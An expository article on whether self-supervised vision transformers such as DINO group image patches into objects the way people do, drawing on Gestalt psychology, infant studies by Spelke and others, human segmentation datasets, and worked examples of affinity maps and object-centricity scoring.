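# Do vision models carve scenes into objects the way humans do?

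## Objects, vision models and the question of a shared ontology

People see a scene as a collection of separate objects. Most people would say that a photograph of two identical mugs on a table, with a hand holding one of them, contains two mugs, a table and a hand. Some computer vision models develop internal structure that resembles this kind of division without being trained on labeled object boundaries. Researchers in psychology and machine learning have begun to test whether these models divide scenes as people do, and in which respects.

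The list of four things is only one of several reasonable ways to divide the photograph. Dividing it by kind gives three regions, because both mugs count as "mug". Dividing it by what moves together groups the held mug with the hand and the arm, which runs out of the frame. Psychologists call a body of matter that holds together and moves as a unit when pushed a Spelke object, after Elizabeth Spelke. A finer division separates out handles, rims and fingernails. A cruder one follows brightness, so that the shaded side of a mug joins the shadow on the table. A model could agree with people on one of these divisions and disagree on another. For example, it might pick out everything that is mug but be unable to tell the left mug from the right.

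In AI research, an ontology is the set of things and kinds that a mind or model uses to represent the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in a system's own representation corresponds to a given human concept. For example, to check that a household robot keeps track of the mug in somebody's hand, and not just of mugs in general, an engineer has to find something inside the network that stands for that mug. If the network divides scenes roughly as people do, it contains such an item, and the engineer has to locate and check it. If the network divides them in some other way, there may be no such item, and a rough translation into human concepts that works on ordinary photographs could fail on odd ones. Objects make a good test case because they are among the most basic concepts people have, and psychologists can measure where people draw the boundaries.

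Two recent papers address the question experimentally. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for the same-object relation, which holds between two small regions of an image when both show the same individual object. Psychologists use the term binding for representing which regions or features belong to the same object. Matching spots on two identical mugs share a category, colour and shape, but the same-object relation does not hold between them because they lie on different mugs. In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) placed two dots on a photograph and timed how long participants took to judge whether the dots lay on one object or two. They then tried to predict those times from the internal representations of various models.

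### How a vision transformer represents an image

Most of the models in this research are vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the first widely used version by adapting the transformer, a network design from language processing, with as few changes as possible. Their model cuts an image into small squares called patches and processes them as a sequence, as a text transformer does with words. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. The grid is the same whatever the image shows, so one patch may fall wholly inside a mug while its neighbour covers parts of the rim, a finger and the table.

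Each patch enters the network as 768 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of its 256 pixels. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size of the model, 1,024 in the "Large"), and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. A stack of layers, 12 in the Base size and 24 in the Large, then revises the result one layer at a time. Dosovitskiy and colleagues use the term "patch embedding" only for the vector before the first layer. Later work also uses it for the vector that represents a patch at any given layer. In this broader sense, which is the useful one here, a patch on the mug's handle has one embedding at layer 3 and another at layer 12.

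A layer revises the embeddings in two steps, starting with attention. The network computes three vectors from each embedding: a query, a key and a value. To update patch *i*, it takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key of every patch, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted sum of all the values to patch *i*'s vector. Each layer runs several of these computations, called "heads", in parallel. In the second step, a small network processes each patch's vector separately, so information can pass between patches only through attention. Li and colleagues conclude that if a vision transformer groups patches into an object such as a mug at all, it must do so through these pairwise exchanges.

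An extra vector, called the class token or summary token, passes through the layers with the patches. It starts with no image content and collects information from the patches by attention, and its final state is used to represent the whole image. This token can record that a picture shows mugs without recording where they are, so work on object grouping mostly examines the patch embeddings.

Convolutional networks, the older standard in computer vision, slide small filters across the image. Each unit in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood, and the network combines information from distant regions only in later layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that every layer has locality, two-dimensional layout and a regular response to shifts built in, so when a mug moves, the pattern of responses moves with it. Their transformer has very little of this built in. Attention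 spans the whole image from the first layer, and at the start of training the position vectors hold no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn spatial relations from data. Two visible pieces of a mug on either side of a finger can thus affect each other in a single step, although neither design contains a component for objects.

Researchers usually test whether a trained model treats two patches as alike by computing the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An affinity map plots the similarity of one patch, such as a patch on the left mug, to every patch in the image. The Gram matrix is the table of similarities between all pairs of patches, and for 196 patches it has 38,416 entries.

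### What the models learn from

Networks with the same architecture can learn to represent different things, depending on their training. Vision models differ a good deal in how much of the human division of scenes into objects their training supplies.

A supervised model learns from labels that people assigned, usually one category per photograph from a fixed list. Training adjusts the network until a classifier attached to the summary token gives the right category. ImageNet, the standard collection, has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a larger version has 14 million in about 21,000. The label for the example photograph might be "coffee mug", which doesn't indicate how many mugs there are or where they are. Other supervised models learn from outlines that people drew around objects, so they are trained directly on how humans divide scenes.

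CLIP learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained an image network and a text network together to match images with their texts in batches of 32,768 pairs. Training raises the similarity between the vectors of true pairs and lowers it for all the mismatched ones. A caption that mentions "two mugs" gives more information than a category label, but it doesn't locate the mugs. Researchers often call this weak supervision because people wrote the text, but not to label the images.

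A self-supervised model learns from images without human labels. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which does this by self-distillation. Two copies of one network, a "student" and a "teacher", receive different crops of the same image, and training adjusts the student so that its output distribution matches the teacher's, by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₛ. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, and two corrections to the teacher's output prevent the networks from producing the same output for every image.

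DINO compares only summary tokens. *DINOv2* (2023) adds a second task that uses patches. Training hides some patches from the student but gives the teacher the whole image, and the student has to match the teacher's output for the hidden patches. The training set grew to 142 million images.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, kept both tasks, enlarged the model from 1.1 billion to 6.7 billion parameters and drew on a core set of 1.689 billion images. They also added a step that bears directly on grouping. In long training runs the similarities between patches become noisy, so that a patch on the mug may come to resemble irrelevant patches elsewhere. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, is a late phase of training that pulls the model's Gram matrix towards the one an earlier version of the same model produced. The loss is

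‖**X**ₛ**X**ₛᵀ − **X**ᵍ**X**ᵍᵀ‖²,

where the rows of **X**ₛ are the current model's patch embeddings, each scaled to length one, and those of **X**ᵍ are the earlier version's. The individual vectors may change freely as long as the pattern of similarities among them stays put. DINOv3's training thus acts on the very quantity that researchers use to look for objects, but the target comes from the model's own past and not from any human outline.

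Masked autoencoding (MAE) uses a different training task. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide a random 75 per cent of an image's patches, pass the rest through the main network, and have a small second network rebuild the missing pixels. They hide so much because a single missing patch is too easy to fill in from its neighbours. The error is measured only on the hidden patches. After training, they keep only the main network.

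Outlines aside, none of these tasks requires a model to tell the two mugs apart. DINO's task can even work against this, because the student's small crop may show the left mug while the teacher's crop shows mostly the right one, and training then pulls the two outputs together. In MAE, a visible handle on one mug helps the model predict the hidden handle on the matching mug. Li and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that models will learn the same-object relation without being required to, because knowing which patches belong together should help with prediction, but this has to be tested by experiment.

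Humans also influence models trained without labels, because people decide what to photograph and tend to frame the things they care about. *DINOv2* selected its images from a pool of 1.2 billion by their visual similarity to existing collections, including ImageNet. Siméoni and colleagues began with some 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, and a tenth of their training batches consist only of ImageNet photographs. If such a model ends up with something like human objects, the way people chose and framed its training images may be part of the reason.

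### Probes

The numbers in an embedding don't directly show what it represents, so researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that tests what can be recovered from a model's internal vectors. Alain and Bengio proposed the simplest kind, the linear probe, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network contributes. The researcher freezes the model, runs it on images with known answers, and collects the vectors at one layer. The probe then learns a weight for each number in the vector, adds up the weighted numbers, and turns the sum into a probability. Its accuracy on new images indicates how accessible the information is at that layer. A probe for the same-object relation takes two patch embeddings and outputs the probability that both patches show the same object.

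Probing has known weaknesses, which Belinkov (2021) reviewed for language models in *Probing Classifiers*. Two of them apply to the mugs. Because the probe learns from human annotations, a large enough probe might learn to separate the mugs even if the model never did. And a successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about the two mugs, but not whether the model uses it.

### The cues that people use

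Comparing vision models with people requires knowing how people divide a scene into objects, as well as finding such a division in a model. Brooks (2015), in *Traditional and new principles of perceptual grouping*, describes perceptual grouping as the process of determining which parts of a scene belong together as objects or patterns. This process is necessary because we rarely see an object as a single unbroken region. In the photograph, fingers divide the visible surface of the held mug into strips, which the visual system has to group together and separate from the skin between them.

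The Gestalt psychologists, a school that began in Germany in the 1910s, looked for properties of the image that make people group its parts. Max Wertheimer published the classic list of these properties, now called Gestalt cues, in 1923 (Wagemans, Elder and colleagues, 2012, *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception*). Most demonstrations of the cues need only dots and lines.

- Proximity: eight dots in a row, spaced so that they stand close together in twos, look like four pairs.
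- Similarity: in a row of evenly spaced dots, two blue and three green, the blue ones form one group and the green ones another.
- Continuity: two curves that cross look like two smooth lines passing through each other, and not like two bent lines that touch at a corner.
- Closure: join up the ends of such a crossing so that the lines enclose space, and people see a bow tie, two closed shapes that meet at a point.
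- Common fate: dots that move in the same direction form a group, even if nothing else sets them apart from the rest.

Figure-ground organization is related to grouping, but Wagemans and colleagues distinguish the two. Figure-ground organization concerns which side of a border has a shape. The standard example is Rubin's picture, which looks like a vase when the central region is the figure and like two faces in profile when the outer regions are. The ground seems to have no shape at the border and to continue behind the figure, as a table does behind the mugs on it.

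Brooks stresses that each cue holds only when other things are equal. In the photograph, similarity groups the two mugs together, while proximity groups one of them with the fingers around it, yet most people still see two mugs and a hand. Familiarity with mugs probably helps. Peterson (2026), in *Gestalt Perception*, reports growing evidence that memories of familiar objects are another grouping cue, although the early Gestalt psychologists believed that grouping happens before memory can affect it.

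## What people count as one object

Gestalt cues help to explain why the strips of mug between somebody's fingers look like one thing, but they don't explain what people mean by "one object". Psychologists use at least four notions: the perceptual unit that the cues produce, the Spelke object, the individual that a person tracks over time, and the member of a named kind. A mug on a table is one object in all four senses, but a shadow, a flock or a pile of laundry is one object in only some of them.

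### Perceptual units

A perceptual unit is a set of regions in the visual field that a person sees as belonging together because of Gestalt cues. The regions need not be physically joined, and the person need not know what they are. Even knowing a figure's real shape may not change how it looks. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, describe a demonstration by Albert Michotte and colleagues with a figure that looks like a triangle when its middle is covered. Participants saw the middle repeatedly and knew the figure's real shape, but it still looked like a simple triangle whenever the cover was in place.

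Psychologists can use attention to measure such units. Egly, Driver and Rafal (1994) showed people two parallel rectangles in outline, briefly brightened one end of one rectangle, and asked them to respond when a target appeared. The target usually appeared at the brightened end. When it appeared elsewhere, people responded faster if it was at the other end of the same rectangle than if it was in the other rectangle, although both places were equally far from the cue. Psychologists call this the same-object advantage. Adeli and colleagues found a similar advantage in photographs, where people were quicker to judge two dots that lay on one object. The rectangle experiment doesn't show which notion of an object guides attention, though, because a closed outline is a good Gestalt unit but could equally be seen as a solid bar.

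### Spelke objects

Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, defines a body through the points on its visible surfaces. Roughly, two neighbouring points are connected if no gap in depth separates them and they remain neighbours as they move. The cohesion principle holds that two points lie on the same object only if a path of connected points links them. The boundedness principle holds that they lie on different objects only if no such path links them. Together these give a complete rule for visible surfaces:

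*a* and *b* lie on the same object if and only if a path of connected surface points runs from *a* to *b*.

Continuity follows from cohesion, because the points of an object have to stay connected for as long as somebody watches. If people represent each point's motion as continuous, the object can't vanish in one place and turn up in another. Similarly, boundedness implies that two objects can't pass through each other, because they can't share a surface point.

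Spelke adds two principles for cases when people can't see whether surfaces are connected. The first, rigidity, is that people take surfaces that move differently to be separate bodies. The second, "no action at a distance", is that they take surfaces that move together to be joined, unless they can see a gap. Spelke (1994) later grouped the principles under cohesion, continuity and contact. Contact means that objects move together if and only if they touch.

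Much of the evidence comes from infants, who know far less than adults about what particular objects look like. When adults divide a scene into objects, an experimenter can hardly tell whether they are using general principles or that knowledge. Kellman and Spelke showed sixteen infants, about four months old, a rod that slid from side to side behind a wooden block, which always hid the rod's middle. Infants look less and less at a display they have seen many times, and longer again at one that seems new. Once an infant's looking time had halved, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed a complete rod and a rod with a gap where the block had been.

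Looking time rose by 32.2 seconds when the broken rod first appeared and by 0.6 seconds when the complete rod first appeared. Sixteen other infants, who had first seen only the top piece move while the bottom stayed still, showed no such preference (7.9 seconds against 8.2). The infants in the main group had apparently taken the two moving ends for one rod. Most of the effect came from the first pair of test displays, and the second pair showed no reliable difference.

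When the rod was stationary, the infants looked about equally at the complete and broken versions (increases of 3.5 and 4.6 seconds), even though its ends lined up and matched in colour and texture, which is enough for adults to see one rod. Infants could tell the two versions apart, since those who had seen either one in full view looked longer at the other. They also did not think that the rod stopped at the edge of the block. When Kellman and Spelke tested another group with two short pieces separated by a gap larger than the block, looking time rose by 6.7 seconds for the pieces and not at all for the complete rod. The infants seem to have seen that the rod continued behind the block without having a definite idea of how.

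Spelke reports the same pattern for objects that touch. Three-month-olds treated two adjacent objects as one unit even when they differed in colour, texture and shape and their edges didn't line up. They treated the objects as two when one moved relative to the other, or when a gap separated them, including a gap in depth. Adults also used colour, texture and form. Poor eyesight is unlikely to explain why the infants didn't use these cues, because other experiments show that young infants notice symmetry, misaligned contours and differences in surface colouring.

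Studies of reaching and touch support the same conclusion. von Hofsten and Spelke (1985), in *Object Perception and Object-Directed Reaching in Infancy*, found that five-month-olds reached for groups of surfaces that formed a unit, rather than simply for whatever was nearer, smaller or moving. Spelke and Arlette Streri had four-month-olds hold two rings under a cloth. Infants whose rings moved independently later looked longer at a picture-like display of joined rings, while those whose rings moved rigidly together looked longer at separated ones. Infants thus make the same kind of division by touch as by sight.

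Infants judge whether an object is connected by its motion in the world, not by the motion of its image across the eye. Philip Kellman and colleagues showed this by putting infants in a moving chair. When a rod stayed still, its image slid across the infants' visual field, and they were undecided about whether it was connected. When the rod moved with the chair, it looked connected to them, even though its image hardly shifted. A still photograph contains neither kind of motion, so a vision model trained on photographs lacks the cue that young infants depend on most.

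Infants begin to use the Gestalt cues later, and gradually. By Spelke's account, they start to join the aligned, matching ends of a stationary figure between five and seven months of age. At seven months they still don't see two separate forms where the visible pieces differ in colour and their edges converge, though children of two and a half do. Infants and adults may differ less than these experiments suggest. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that infants of three to four months also respond to proximity and to a shared enclosing region.

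### Tracked individuals and named kinds

A tracked individual is whatever a person follows as the same thing from one moment to the next. Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992) explained this tracking with "object files", temporary records that the visual system opens for things in view and updates as they move and change. Continuity in space and time keeps a file attached to its object, so somebody watching the sky can follow the same thing while taking it first for a bird and then for a plane.

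In their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside simple shapes and vanished, and the empty shapes moved to new places. A letter then appeared in one of the shapes, and participants named it. They were faster when the letter had appeared earlier in that same shape than when it had appeared in a different one. They had seen the letter before in both cases, so prior exposure alone doesn't explain the difference. Participants had evidently linked the letter to a particular shape and kept that link as the shape moved.

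Young infants use continuity too. Spelke and colleagues showed four-month-olds an object that passed behind two screens in turn. In one version, it crossed the space between the screens. In the other, an object disappeared behind one screen and, after a pause, an object came out from behind the other, but nothing crossed the space between. Infants who had seen this second version later looked longer at one object than at two, as though they had counted two. A repeat with a control group confirmed this result, but infants who had seen the continuous version didn't differ from the controls. There is therefore better evidence that infants infer two objects from a break in the path than that they infer one object from an unbroken path.

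In another sense, an object is one member of a named kind, such as "dog", "mug" or "person". These nouns come with a rule for counting (where one dog ends and the next begins) and a rule for persistence (what a dog can undergo and still be that dog). People rely on kinds when they can't see enough of an object. Kellman and Spelke note that somebody who knows stringed instruments can grasp the full shape of a cello that is mostly hidden behind its player.

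Children acquire these rules gradually. When Elizabeth Shipley and Barbara Shepperson (1990) asked preschoolers to count forks, one of which was broken in two, the children often counted each separate piece, where an adult would count whole forks. Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996) showed infants a toy duck coming out from one side of a screen and going back, then a ball doing the same on the other side. Twelve-month-olds were surprised when the screen came down to reveal only one object, but ten-month-olds were surprised only if they had seen both toys at the same time. Infants can evidently use position and path to tell how many objects there are before they can use the objects' kinds.

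### Where the notions disagree

The table lists the number of objects under each notion in seven awkward cases. Experiments bear on the entries for shadows, touching bodies and half-hidden things, and most of the others come from applying the definitions.

| Case | Perceptual unit | Spelke object | Tracked individual | Named kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle of a mug | One, as a part | None of its own; it belongs to the mug | One, if attention follows it | One handle |
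| Pile of laundry | One | One at rest; several when somebody pulls out a sock | One until it scatters | One pile, many socks |
| Two people holding hands | Usually two | One by connection; two by their separate movements | Two | Two people, one couple |
| Shadow | One | None | One | One shadow |
| Hole | Disputed | None; it has no surface | One, if it moves with its surroundings | One hole |
| Dog half hidden by a post | One | One if it moves; undecided if it is still | One | One dog |
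| Flock of starlings | One | As many as there are birds | The flock, or a few of the birds | One flock, many starlings |

Shadows are the clearest example of something people see, follow and name that is not a body. Van de Walle, Rubenstein and Spelke (1998) point out that shadows merge when they meet and break apart when they pass from one surface to another, which violates cohesion. They also move with an object and a light source without having to touch either, which violates contact.

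Two people holding hands are a harder case. Their visible surfaces are connected for as long as the grip lasts, so they count as one body under cohesion and boundedness, but rigidity suggests two as soon as they sway differently. Spelke acknowledges a related limit with a horse and rider, which touch and move together, so her principles don't determine where one ends and the other begins. The principles do rule out many wrong answers, such as an object made of the rider's head and a tree behind it. She suggests that finding the border may require knowledge of horses and people.

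Birds that fly in the same direction look like a group, however far apart they are, because of the Gestalt cue of common fate. But a flock is not a single Spelke object, because common motion counts as a sign of connection only where no gap is visible, and sky is visible between the birds. A hole is hard to classify as figure or ground. Its edge seems to belong to the surrounding surface, which should leave the hole without a shape, yet people readily describe holes as round or square.

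### How far people agree about natural images

People also differ from one another in how they divide a scene. The standard evidence is a collection of photographs that people divided by hand for a Berkeley study, *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images*. Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues (2001) asked participants to divide each photograph into pieces, each of which "represents a distinguished thing in the image". They suggested between 2 and 20 pieces of about equal importance but let participants choose the number. Their first analysis covered 50 photographs and 10 people from a graduate course in computer vision. The number of pieces in a single photograph could differ by a factor of ten from one person to another.

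Martin and colleagues didn't regard all of that as disagreement. They picture each person's view of a scene as a tree, with a table setting that divides into mugs and mugs that divide into handles and bodies. Two people may share the tree and stop at different levels. Their measure of error therefore ignores differences of this sort. Write *R*(*S*, *p*) for the piece that contains pixel *p* in division *S*. The error at *p* is

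*E*(*S*₁, *S*₂, *p*) = |*R*(*S*₁, *p*) ∖ *R*(*S*₂, *p*)| / |*R*(*S*₁, *p*)|,

the share of the first person's piece that falls outside the second person's. Suppose that Anna outlines a whole mug and Ben outlines its handle separately. At a pixel on the handle, Ben's piece lies wholly inside Anna's, and the error from Ben to Anna is zero. If Clara instead draws one piece around the handle and the fingers on it, her piece and Anna's cut across each other, and the error is above zero in both directions.

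Martin and colleagues average the error over an image's pixels in two ways. The global measure requires the same person's division to be finer throughout the image, while the local measure lets either person's be finer in different places. For two people's divisions of the same photograph, the global error averaged 0.11 and the local error 0.07. For divisions of different photographs, the averages were 0.39 and 0.30. Normalized Cuts, an algorithm that groups pixels by contour and texture, differed from people by 0.28 and 0.22 when it had to produce the same number of pieces as they did.

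Once level of detail is set aside, people disagree about a quarter as much as unrelated outlines do. This suggests much of the raw disagreement is about parts and wholes, but it doesn't give an exact share. The measures are lenient. Leaving the whole image in one piece counts as zero error against any other division, so when one person draws two pieces and another draws twenty, some of the agreement is automatic. An experiment by Leo Grady and colleagues, which Zitnick and Parikh (2012) summarize, supports the same reading. People who were given a box around the target outlined it consistently and didn't need to recognize it to do so. Telling people which whole is meant apparently removes much of the uncertainty.

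Outlines have faults as a measure of perception. Vacher, Launay and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring uncertainty in human visual segmentation*, note that smooth curves take less effort to draw than jagged ones, so people may draw smoother borders than they see. One drawing per person also gives no idea of how sure that person was. They replaced drawing with many quick judgments about whether two marked points belong to the same segment, and worked back from the answers to a map. The map gives each point *i* a probability *p*ᵢ[*k*] of belonging to each segment *k*, and the chance of a "same" answer for points *i* and *j* is

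*p*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *p*ᵢ[*k*] *p*ⱼ[*k*].

If one point is certainly on the mug and another is equally likely to be on the mug or the hand, people should answer "same" half the time.

Vacher and colleagues collected such judgments from 64 people on eight photographs and let them choose the level of detail. The method could recover up to five segments per photograph, but it found only three in six photographs and two in the others. The uncertain areas were understandable ones, such as dry grass, which participants sometimes grouped with the ground and sometimes apart from it, and thin branches, which they sometimes joined to the sky showing through them. Each map pooled eight people's answers, so it can't show whether individuals wavered or differed from one another.

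Later work with the same method separates the two. In *Natural scene segmentation dynamics reveal iterative Bayesian inference*, Biswas, Vacher and colleagues (2026) told 21 people how many segments to use, and built a map for each person and image from their 35,013 judgments. The maps looked broadly alike across people and followed meaningful things, such as an elk, the water and the grass. Yet 35 per cent of individual answers contradicted the map built from the same person's answers. That is high, because even random answers would contradict a map only about 43 per cent of the time if both had the same share of "different" pairs as people's answers, 69 per cent.

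The contradictions were partly systematic. Biswas and colleagues found that people leaned towards "same" for points close together and "different" for points far apart, whatever their own map implied. Reaction times fit this bias, since people took longer to answer "same" and less time to answer "different" as the distance grew. Brief viewing must also have contributed to the contradictions, since the image and the points were on screen together for only 150 milliseconds.

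*A Multimodal Framework for Understanding Perceptual Segmentation of Natural Scenes In Autism* (Williams, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rate of contradiction, 35 per cent, among 24 non-autistic participants, and 36 per cent among 13 autistic participants. The non-autistic samples in the two studies come from the same laboratory and may overlap, so the matching rate may not be independent confirmation. Agreement between people was much better. On average, two non-autistic participants' maps of the same image shared more than 80 times as much information as they did after the researchers scrambled one of them.

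Some differences between people remained even with the number of segments fixed. Some people made a splash of water its own segment, others merged it with the water behind it, and others split it in two. A splash has no agreed boundary, and neither does grass thinning out into soil, so people segmenting them aren't choosing between a familiar part and a familiar whole.

People largely agree on what counts as one object when researchers choose clear cases. Participants in the two-dot experiment by Adeli and colleagues gave the expected answer 90 per cent of the time, but the researchers had first removed images in which the intended object was ambiguous. Such high agreement holds for well-bounded things like mugs and dogs, but can't be assumed for scenes in general. *Are we ready to tackle perceptual segmentation of natural scenes?* (Coen-Cagli and Mamassian, 2025), by two of the researchers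 behind the same-or-different method, describes current understanding of how people divide natural images as rudimentary.

### Whether people find objects or impose them

Philosophers disagree about whether the world comes divided into ordinary objects or people divide it that way. Part of the dispute is about the mind. Spelke traces to David Hume and David Wiggins the view that people can perceive the boundaries of particular kinds of object, but not of objects in general. W. V. Quine, in *Word and Object* (1960), made a related argument about language. A linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past can't tell by pointing whether the word means a rabbit or an undetached part of a rabbit, because pointing at one is also pointing at the other. In this tradition, as Spelke describes it, children start with sensations and build objects from them by acting on things or learning words.

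The infant studies are the best reply to the claim that kinds are always necessary. Four-month-olds have hardly any words and know few kinds, but they already take two moving ends for one rod. Wilson Geisler and Abhranil Das make a more general argument in an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *Perceptual Organization* session. They argue that some low-level grouping has to come first, because recognition has to start from something and people have to be able to learn new objects. This is compatible with the weaker claim that kinds complete the grouping, as they may with the horse and rider.

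The other part of the dispute is about the world, and experiments on infants can't settle it. In *The Concept of Identity* (1982), Eli Hirsch imagined people who have no word for cars but speak of "incars". An incar is a car, or part of a car, that is inside a garage. When we would say a car drives out, they say an incar shrinks at the door and disappears. They can describe every event that we can. If nothing about the physical world makes cars better candidates for objects than incars, our preference for cars is a fact about us.

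A defender of ordinary objects can answer that there is a physical reason to count cars, rather than incars, as objects. If someone pulls the bumper, the whole car moves, on both sides of the garage door, and no physical change takes place at the line where an incar is supposed to end. Similarly, if someone lifts a mug by the handle, the rim comes along while the table stays where it is. Anyone who had to predict or move things would therefore do better with mugs than with objects like incars, whatever language they spoke.

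Some metaphysicians accept all of this but deny that it settles what exists. In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen argued that contact isn't enough for several things to make up a further thing, since two people who shake hands don't create a new object. He held that things compose something only when their activity constitutes a life, so there are dogs but no mugs, only particles arranged like a mug. David Lewis argued in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that every collection of things forms a whole, including a mug together with half a dog, and that people ignore most of these wholes. His reason was that any line between collections that form a whole and collections that don't would have to be vague, but whether something exists can't be vague. Rutar and colleagues list other positions, including the view that there is exactly one object, of which everything is a part.

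The usual defence of common sense is that the existence of mugs is more certain than any premise in these arguments. We can also leave open whether mugs exist and ask which boundaries a learner with other interests would have reason to draw. That reason is strongest for Spelke objects, because pulling on a thing tests its boundary without relying on human opinion. It is weaker for a handle, which is a unit mainly for somebody with a hand to grip it. It is weaker still for a pile of laundry, where the right number of objects depends on whether the person wants to move the pile or find a matching sock.

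## What it means for a model to contain a division into objects

A person can count the things in the photograph of the mugs or draw around them, but a vision model trained without outlines does neither. It produces patch embeddings and a summary token, and none of the numbers in them marks where a mug ends. When researchers write about such a model's "grouping", they may mean how similar its patch embeddings are to one another at some layer, which is a matter of degree, or they may mean a set of segments that some procedure computes from the embeddings. The segments depend on the procedure as well as the model, so changing the procedure can make the same model look good or bad at finding objects.

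### Similarities between patches

The cosine similarity of two embeddings **u** and **v** is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(**u**, **v**) = **u**·**v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖).

Suppose that a model used only two numbers per patch and gave six patches of the photograph the following embeddings. The numbers are invented.

| Patch | Where it lies | Embedding | Similarity to A |
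|---|---|---|---|
| A | Body of the held mug | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| B | Rim of the held mug | (24, 7) | 0.96 |
| C | Handle of the held mug | (3, 4) | 0.60 |
| D | Body of the other mug | (12, 5) | 0.92 |
| E | Finger beside the handle | (5, 12) | 0.38 |
| F | Table | (−3, 4) | −0.60 |

The handle's dot product with A is 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3, and their lengths are 1 and 5, so the similarity is 3/5. The last column is the affinity map of patch A. For a real image, researchers usually show the map as a picture in which the patches most similar to A are brightest.

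Each of the other patches has an affinity map, and the six maps together form the Gram matrix **XX**ᵀ, where **X** is the matrix of scaled embeddings.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.60 |
| B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.63 | −0.35 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | −0.25 |
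| E | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| F | −0.60 | −0.35 | 0.28 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Even the full matrix is not yet a division into objects. If two patches "match" when their similarity is above 0.5, then the mug's body matches its handle (0.60) and the handle matches the finger (0.97), but the body does not match the finger (0.38). Matching therefore can't mean belonging to the same object, because if the body and handle belong to one object, and the handle and finger belong to one object, then all three do. Getting segments from the matrix requires a rule for resolving such conflicts, and different rules give different segments.

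### Scoring an affinity map against an outline

Adeli and colleagues avoid both the rule and the choice of a single threshold. They take the affinity map of the patch under the central dot and compare it with the outline that annotators drew around the object there. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of the object's patches that lie above it, and the false positive rate is the share of all other patches that do. Lowering the threshold step by step for patch A gives these rates:

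| Threshold | Patches above it | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | A, B | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.90 | A, B, D | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.50 | A, B, C, D | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.30 | A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 2/3 |
| −1.00 | All six | 1 | 1 |

The object-centricity score is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. Here the curve has a height of 2/3 over the first third of the axis and 1 over the rest, so the area is 2/9 + 2/3 = 8/9, or about 0.89. A more intuitive way to get the same number is to pair each of the three patches on the held mug with each of the three patches off it, and count how often the patch on the mug is more similar to A. This is true of eight of the nine pairs. The exception is the handle paired with the other mug, which resembles A more than the handle does. A score of 1 means that every patch on the object ranks above every patch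 off it, and random similarities would give 0.5 on average.

Adeli and colleagues score a whole model by averaging the two rates over all their trials and drawing one curve. In the Base-size DINOv3, deeper layers have larger areas under the curve, and the 12 attention heads of the last layer have broadly similar curves.

A model can score well without separating objects of the same kind. For example, suppose 20 patches of a photograph show the held mug, 20 show the other mug and 156 show everything else. A model that ranks both mugs above everything else, but orders their patches at random, would score (156 + 10)/176, or 0.94. A high score is therefore good evidence that similarities follow the outlines of objects, but only weak evidence that they separate individual objects of the same kind.

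The score also depends on which vectors the researcher compares. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) used an earlier version with the query, key or value vectors of the last layer, and reported whichever did best for each model. Queries and keys generally did better than values. MAE scored higher than the original DINO in that version but lower in the 2026 version, which uses the layer's output instead. The 2026 version also starts from the central dot rather than the peripheral one.

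A perfect score is also undesirable. Adeli and colleagues point out that embeddings organized entirely around object boundaries would amount to a segmentation map and lose the finer detail that other visual tasks need. A model that scored exactly 1 for whole mugs might be unable to distinguish a handle from a rim.

### Attention maps of the summary token

Interest in this structure grew out of a different readout, the attention from DINO's summary token to each patch in the last layer. In 2021 Caron and colleagues plotted this attention and saw the shapes of objects. Different heads highlighted different things, including small or partly hidden ones. For each head, they kept the most heavily weighted patches that together made up 60 per cent of its attention. They compared this segment with annotators' outlines by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. With the best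 head for each model, a small DINO network scored 45.9 per cent on a standard set of photographs, compared with 27.3 for the same architecture trained on category labels and 22.0 for a random baseline.

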